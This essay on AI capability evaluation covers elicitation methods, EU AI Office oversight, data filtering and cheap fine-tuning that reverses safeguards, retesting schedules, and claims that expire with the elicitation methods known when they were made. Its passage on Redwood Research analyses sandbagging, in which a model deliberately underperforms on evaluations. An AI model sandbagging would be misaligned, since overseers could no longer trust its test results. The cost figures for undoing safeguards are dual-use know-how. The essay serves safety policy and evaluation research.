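Secrecy is a larger difference. A company that invents a better filter wants to sell it, so regulators hear about it. A company that invents a better scaffold may keep it as an advantage for its own products, and one that finds a reliable way to elicit weapons skills from a model has good reason not to publish it. The state of the art regulators can observe may therefore be well behind the best methods in use.

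The AI Office is better placed than the public to compare companies' elicitation methods. Signatories have to describe in their reports how they elicited each model's capabilities, and the Office receives these reports without redactions except where national security law requires them. Unlike a competitor, it could notice that three companies fine-tune on expert-written examples and a fourth does not, and ask the fourth why without revealing what prompted the question.

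The AI Office has no such view of attackers' methods, because a criminal gang with an unusually good method will not report it. But signatories are supposed to match what relevant misuse actors can do. Evaluators could use every method in the Office's files and still fall short of *A(B, t)*, the best score available with their budget at that date.

Laws on security against burglars and hackers use general clauses even though attackers keep their methods secret. Since 2018, for example, EU data protection law has required companies to take account of the state of the art when they secure personal data. This requirement is workable partly because a break-in often leaves traces that defenders can study to improve their security. Someone who elicits a dangerous ability from a downloaded model, however, leaves no trace on the developer's servers, so the developer may not learn that the method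 exists until someone uses the result.

### Asking for reasons instead of keeping a list

The lack of an official list is a limited problem. German courts and agencies have applied openly worded rules to reactors for decades, and the judge in the tugboat case needed no list of approved radios. The register that The Future Society proposes would have tiered access, so the AI Office could hold sensitive details that the public version leaves out. This would ease the worry about helping attackers, but the register would still need constant revision.

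Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep track of why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method they rely on, and to give the AI Office those reasons on request. They must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. An official could therefore ask in 2030 why a company stopped eliciting a model's capabilities when it did in 2026.

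The measure is less strict than the American procedure for air permits, which requires applicants to justify rejecting each stronger method. The Code requires signatories to justify the methods they relied on, but doesn't explicitly require them to explain why they left others out. The AI Office could close this gap with a standard question about which published methods from the past six months the evaluators did not try, and why.

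An official who doubted an answer could run the rejected method on the model. Uuk summarises an open letter from November in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties currently depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. For elicitation, the EU would need to hire people who can recognise a weak excuse for not trying a method, and they would have to be nearly as skilled as the evaluators whose work they check.

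## Whether any criterion can be more than provisional

Evaluators who finish testing a model in March with a budget of *B* have evidence only about that date and that budget:

*A(B, March)* < threshold

People who rely on the claim usually also want *A(b, u)* to stay below the threshold for every budget *b* an attacker might have and every date *u* on which someone could still use the model.

The strong thesis is that a stopping criterion can justify only the claim that the methods tried by a given date failed to elicit a capability, because those failures are weak evidence about what new methods would elicit.

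The thesis holds for claims that rest on tests alone. Some claims have other support, which might last longer.

### Proof and forecast

A model's weights are fixed numbers, so a claim such as "No prompt of up to 1,000 tokens makes this model write a working attack on that program" is a definite mathematical statement, and a proof of it would hold permanently. But there are far too many prompts to check one by one, and a shorter proof would need a detailed account of how the model works, which nobody has for a large model. Even a proof would not cover scaffolds that run the model thousands of times, or fine-tuning, which changes the weights.

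In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) ask what a proof that covers fine-tuning would look like. They define a certificate as a guaranteed minimum number of training steps that an attacker needs to reach a given level of performance. They prove that recovery isn't guaranteed to be slow even if the released model holds no information about the dangerous subject.

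Their simplest counterexample is a model with one adjustable number, *a*. The input *x* is either 1 or −1, the right answer is *x*, and the model answers *a* × *x*. At *a* = 0 it always answers zero, so its answers carry no information about the right one. A single training step moves *a* to 1, after which every answer is right.

They conclude that a certificate also has to limit how fast an attack can make progress, and they define the certificate relative to a stated family of attacks. Unlike a test, a certificate of this kind would not go out of date, but it would cover only the attacks in that family, and an attacker could use one from outside it.

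In a November post, Apollo Research (2024), which tests models for scheming, warned of an "evals gap" between the evaluations that safety policies rely on and those that exist. It wrote that the field had no principled way to quantify how hard evaluators had tried. A commenter on the post doubted that anyone could show that a model lacks an ability under any future elicitation technique, because this would take something close to a complete science of AI.

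In a forum reply collected in *All of Marius Hobbhahn's Comments + Replies*, the Apollo researcher thought that strict guarantees could not cover future techniques, but that evaluators could learn to forecast a range of capabilities. A developer would then treat a model differently if, for example, the 95% upper bound of the range crossed the threshold. Such forecasts would need scaling laws for AI agents and a decent sense of how fast elicitation improves. A team could report that it had spent $1 million and ten person-years, and predict what ten, 100 or 1,000 times as much would achieve.

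The thesis applies only partly to a forecast, which already allows for new methods. A better scaffold refutes the forecast only if the new score falls outside its range. But forecasters have to base that range on past gains, which have run from zero on one benchmark to 46 points on another, so a realistic range would often be too wide to clear a model near its threshold.

Other people can at least check a developer's forecasts. Suppose a developer gives each of ten models a 5% chance of crossing its threshold within a year, and three of them do. If the 5% estimates were right and the cases were independent, three or more crossings would happen only about 1% of the time, so the developer was almost certainly too confident. The record would probably make the forecasts look better than they were, since it includes only the crossings that someone finds and reports.

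### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

A model that was never trained on text about a subject may be unable to help with it, however it is prompted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how long this inability lasts under fine-tuning. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one of them on unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, they listed terms from papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and dropped every document that contained two or more of those terms. This removed 8–9% of the documents.

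Researchers measured knowledge with questions about harmless topics close to weapons work. On the harder format, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored at about chance. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models withstood when the knowledge was suppressed after training. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

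The filtered models could still use dangerous facts they were given, and did well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer. None of the defences in the study survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, warns that tools such as online search can give a model what its training left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find such passages can read them without a model, so the model may add little. This is fair for single facts, but less so if the model is better than its user at combining them.

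Follow-up work in 2026 had mixed results. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that cause concern are much larger than the ones tested.

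Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models against medical text at regular intervals during pretraining. They counted how many tokens of medical articles an attacker needed to undo the effect. For a filtered model with about one billion parameters, the attacker needed about 0.1 million tokens without the added suppression and 2.1 million with it, about 20 times as many. In their smallest model, the suppression only tripled the number.

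These multiples look less impressive in dollars. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the cost of one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* at about $50 and the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100. They also kept viral proteins out of the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and fine-tuning on those proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. The hypothetical criminal gang with $200,000 could pay for 4,000 runs at $50 each.

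Rosati and colleagues also retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that a change to a model's weights that took little compute and left its answers unchanged could eliminate the filtered model's advantage. They limit this finding to their own attack and training budget. Still, O'Brien and colleagues had tested more fine-tuning than any earlier study they compared, and new methods weakened their result within 14 months. This suggests that a claim that a safeguard resists fine-tuning should be read as applying to the methods available when it was tested.

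Filtering supports a claim that a model lacks a capability in a way that failed prompts can't, because an attacker has to supply what the model never learned. The claim holds only until an attacker has both the data and the skill to use it. Maiwald and colleagues note that their price assumes a suitable dataset, which may not always exist, and that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model. Filtering could offer real protection where the critical knowledge is in a few experts' heads. It probably does much less against hacking, because the necessary skills overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

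### A model far too weak for the task

Evaluators can conclude without a fine-tuning campaign that GPT-2, from 2019, cannot run a 32-step attack on a company network. A negative claim is most durable when the model is this weak, because it holds even if evaluators missed the best elicitation method and underestimated the model by a wide margin.

The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough idea of how long such a margin lasts. Suppose the weakest model that can do a dangerous task used 10,000 times as much training compute as the model being evaluated. If new methods were worth a tenfold increase in training compute every year, the weaker model would catch up in four years. It would take more than eight years at Anthropic's informal figure of threefold a year, and about two and a half at the highest estimate by Lifland and colleagues, which is 40-fold.

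These dates are probably much too early. Nobody expects the gains to continue at that pace for one old model, and the estimates include methods that use far more computation per answer. Even so, the claim assumes that the margin is larger than all future gains combined, and that the model, not a program in its scaffold, is solving the tasks.

Redwood Research makes a narrower argument about sandbagging that relies on models being weak. A model that can't work out a sandbagging strategy can't carry one out, so a developer that establishes this could rely on prompting a version of the model that doesn't refuse, without fine-tuning it for each dangerous task. Redwood compares the situation to a warden asking a prisoner to try to escape, to test the prisoner's cleverness. Most people in the prisoner's place would see at once why they shouldn't try too hard, but Redwood thought the models of the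 time could barely reason this way, and not reliably.

But "this model cannot plan to sandbag" is itself a negative capability claim, so evaluators need some reason to think they elicited that ability well. The claim also becomes harder to defend with every generation of models. Evaluators can therefore keep relying on a model's weakness mainly when few people worry about that model.

### Testing again while the developer still has control

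Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests as methods change, which suits models on a developer's own servers. Redwood divides a changing deployment into short periods, treats the conditions in each as fixed, and has the developer retest the model for each one.

The length of each period should depend on the distance to the threshold:

longest safe interval = (threshold − score) ÷ (points that better elicitation adds each year)

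The invented model scored 44% against a threshold of 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute added eight points. If compute grew tenfold a year, the developer would have to test again within nine months. The limit would be between five and six months at 40-fold a year, and about 19 months at threefold. These intervals assume steady progress, but one very good scaffold could close the six-point gap in a week.

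An attacker who can reach a model only through the developer's website can't fine-tune it without permission or alter its activations, so fewer elicitation methods matter.

The approach assumes that the weights stay secure, as Redwood states. The developer also has to hear of new methods and be willing to restrict a product that customers depend on. If a criminal finds a better method first, the next test comes too late to prevent the harm. Redwood's scheme doesn't refute the strong thesis, because it is designed for each claim to expire and be replaced by a new one.

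### How cryptographers live with provisional claims

Cryptographers have worked this way for decades. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in everyday use are unbreakable. Designers publish a cipher, others spend years attacking it, and trust in it grows as the attacks fail. Anthropic (2026) described the practice in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

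Cryptographers also have a common unit of effort, the number of operations the best known attack needs. A cipher's stated strength therefore openly depends on which attacks are known at the time.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published new results on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers hope it will withstand quantum computers. Anthropic obtained the results with unreleased Claude models, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes them more efficient.

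The number of operations the attack needs grows surprisingly slowly with the size *n* of each structured component, roughly as *n*^(log *n*). Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises *n*^(log₂ *n*) from 2^64 to 2^81, whereas an attack that needs 2^*n* operations would go from 2^256 to 2^512. The real attack has far larger constants than this simplified formula, so it is very slow at the sizes people use.

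The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed the attack the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the current US standards. Those standards also gain strength by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so the slow growth doesn't apply to them directly. CIRG concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards, but expected others to improve it soon. On 3 December NIST (2026), which sets the standards, announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident. It also asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections because AI is advancing so quickly.

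CIRG's treatment of failed attacks is the closest parallel to elicitation. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG counted this, together with other findings of Anthropic's, as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure. It also urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted, and how much effort they had spent on each. An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a capability should give readers the same information. The strength of CIRG's evidence also depends on elicitation, because a company that got less out of its model than it could have would also have missed attacks.

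It can be a mistake to trust a system because it has survived past attacks. That week, *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to Anthropic, which found weaknesses separately from OpenAI, the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. People had relied on these systems all along, and no earlier attack had made the flaws public.

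Replacing a system has its own uncertainty, because the new one has had less time to fail. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the US National Security Agency's call for an immediate switch, because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new.

A long record of failed attacks is still much better evidence in cryptography than in elicitation, because anyone can download a standard cipher and try to break it, and success makes a researcher's reputation. Only a few people can test an unreleased model, often for just a few weeks, and much of what they learn stays private.

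Cryptographers, too, depart from the norm when a result is dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) wrote that academic cryptographers had largely kept silent about the unpublished findings. Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had sworn secrecy. Work on eliciting biological weapons skills is usually subject to similar secrecy.

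Cryptographers can tolerate provisional trust partly because they can replace a cipher. CIRG recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that one scheme can quickly replace another. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. A developer can replace a hosted model in a similar way, but published weights are more like encrypted messages that someone has already copied. In the press release that Schneier quotes, the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting such data now to decrypt it later. A new cipher will not protect those copies.

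### A date-indexed claim written out

Claims about AI models could state their limits just as openly. A full claim about the invented model that scored 44% might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Weights saved on 2 March 2026, on the developer's servers, with a terminal but no web access |
| Threshold | 50% of 100 hacking tasks |
| Result | 44% over 500 runs, with a margin of about four points for chance |
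| Methods and date | Nine scaffolds, automated prompt search and fine-tuning on 300 worked examples, chosen from everything the team knew of on 20 March, with written reasons for leaving out two published scaffolds |
| Budget | $200,000 in total, and at most 50 million tokens per run |
| Staff and access | Three engineers with years of experience in hacking scaffolds, for 20 working days, with refusals removed and the model's reasoning visible; the same team recovered 90% of the hidden ability in a password-locked model |
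| Capability curve | Still rising, from 41% at 25 million tokens to 44% at 50 million |
| Events that void the claim | A new method that adds more than three points on a similar model; theft or release of the weights; further training or new tools; an incident in which the model did one of the tasks it had failed; 1 September 2026, if none of these has happened earlier |

The entry for methods covers only the methods the team knew, but the method set also includes methods that other people keep secret. An outsider with a private scaffold could therefore show the claim to be false on the day the developer signs it.

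The capability curve is the weakest point. It rose three points over the last doubling of tokens. If it kept rising at that rate, the model would reach 47% at 100 million tokens and 50% at 200 million. The claim therefore gives no assurance against an attacker who can pay for runs four times as long.

### Whether so hedged a claim can guide a decision

An executive or regulator deciding whether to allow a release may fairly complain that this table doesn't give them a yes or no answer. The claim comes with a budget, a list of exceptions and an expiry date, and a bare statement that the model is below the threshold would be easier to act on.

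It would also hide facts that should affect the decision. The table shows that the developer should first test the model at 200 million tokens. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, so 500 runs at four times that limit might cost $20,000, a tenth of what the developer has already spent.

If that test came back at 47%, the claim could reasonably support hosting the model until September, with another test before then. It would not support publishing the weights, because people would still have copies long after the claim expired.

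The complaint is stronger when nobody can tell whether the claim still holds. A theft may go unnoticed, and a gang won't announce its new scaffold, so a claim can become void while everyone still relies on it. A fixed expiry date limits the damage only if something happens when it passes. For example, a rule could treat a model as over the threshold once its claim lapses, so the developer must add safeguards or test again. Without such a rule, the hedges mostly protect the developer, which can point to them after an accident.

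The budget, attacker and expiry date attached to a claim would protect the developer even more if it could choose them after seeing the results. A regulator, or the developer's own policy, can prevent this by fixing them before testing begins. If the claim then fails to meet those terms, the answer to the release question is no, however carefully the developer words the claim.

Copies of published weights can remain in use after any expiry date. A developer can still justify publishing a model that is far too weak for the task, or one that adds nothing to what people can already download. Neither argument applies to a powerful model just below a threshold, so its developer would have to forecast how likely it is to cross the threshold while copies are still useful, and argue that the benefits of publishing are worth that risk.
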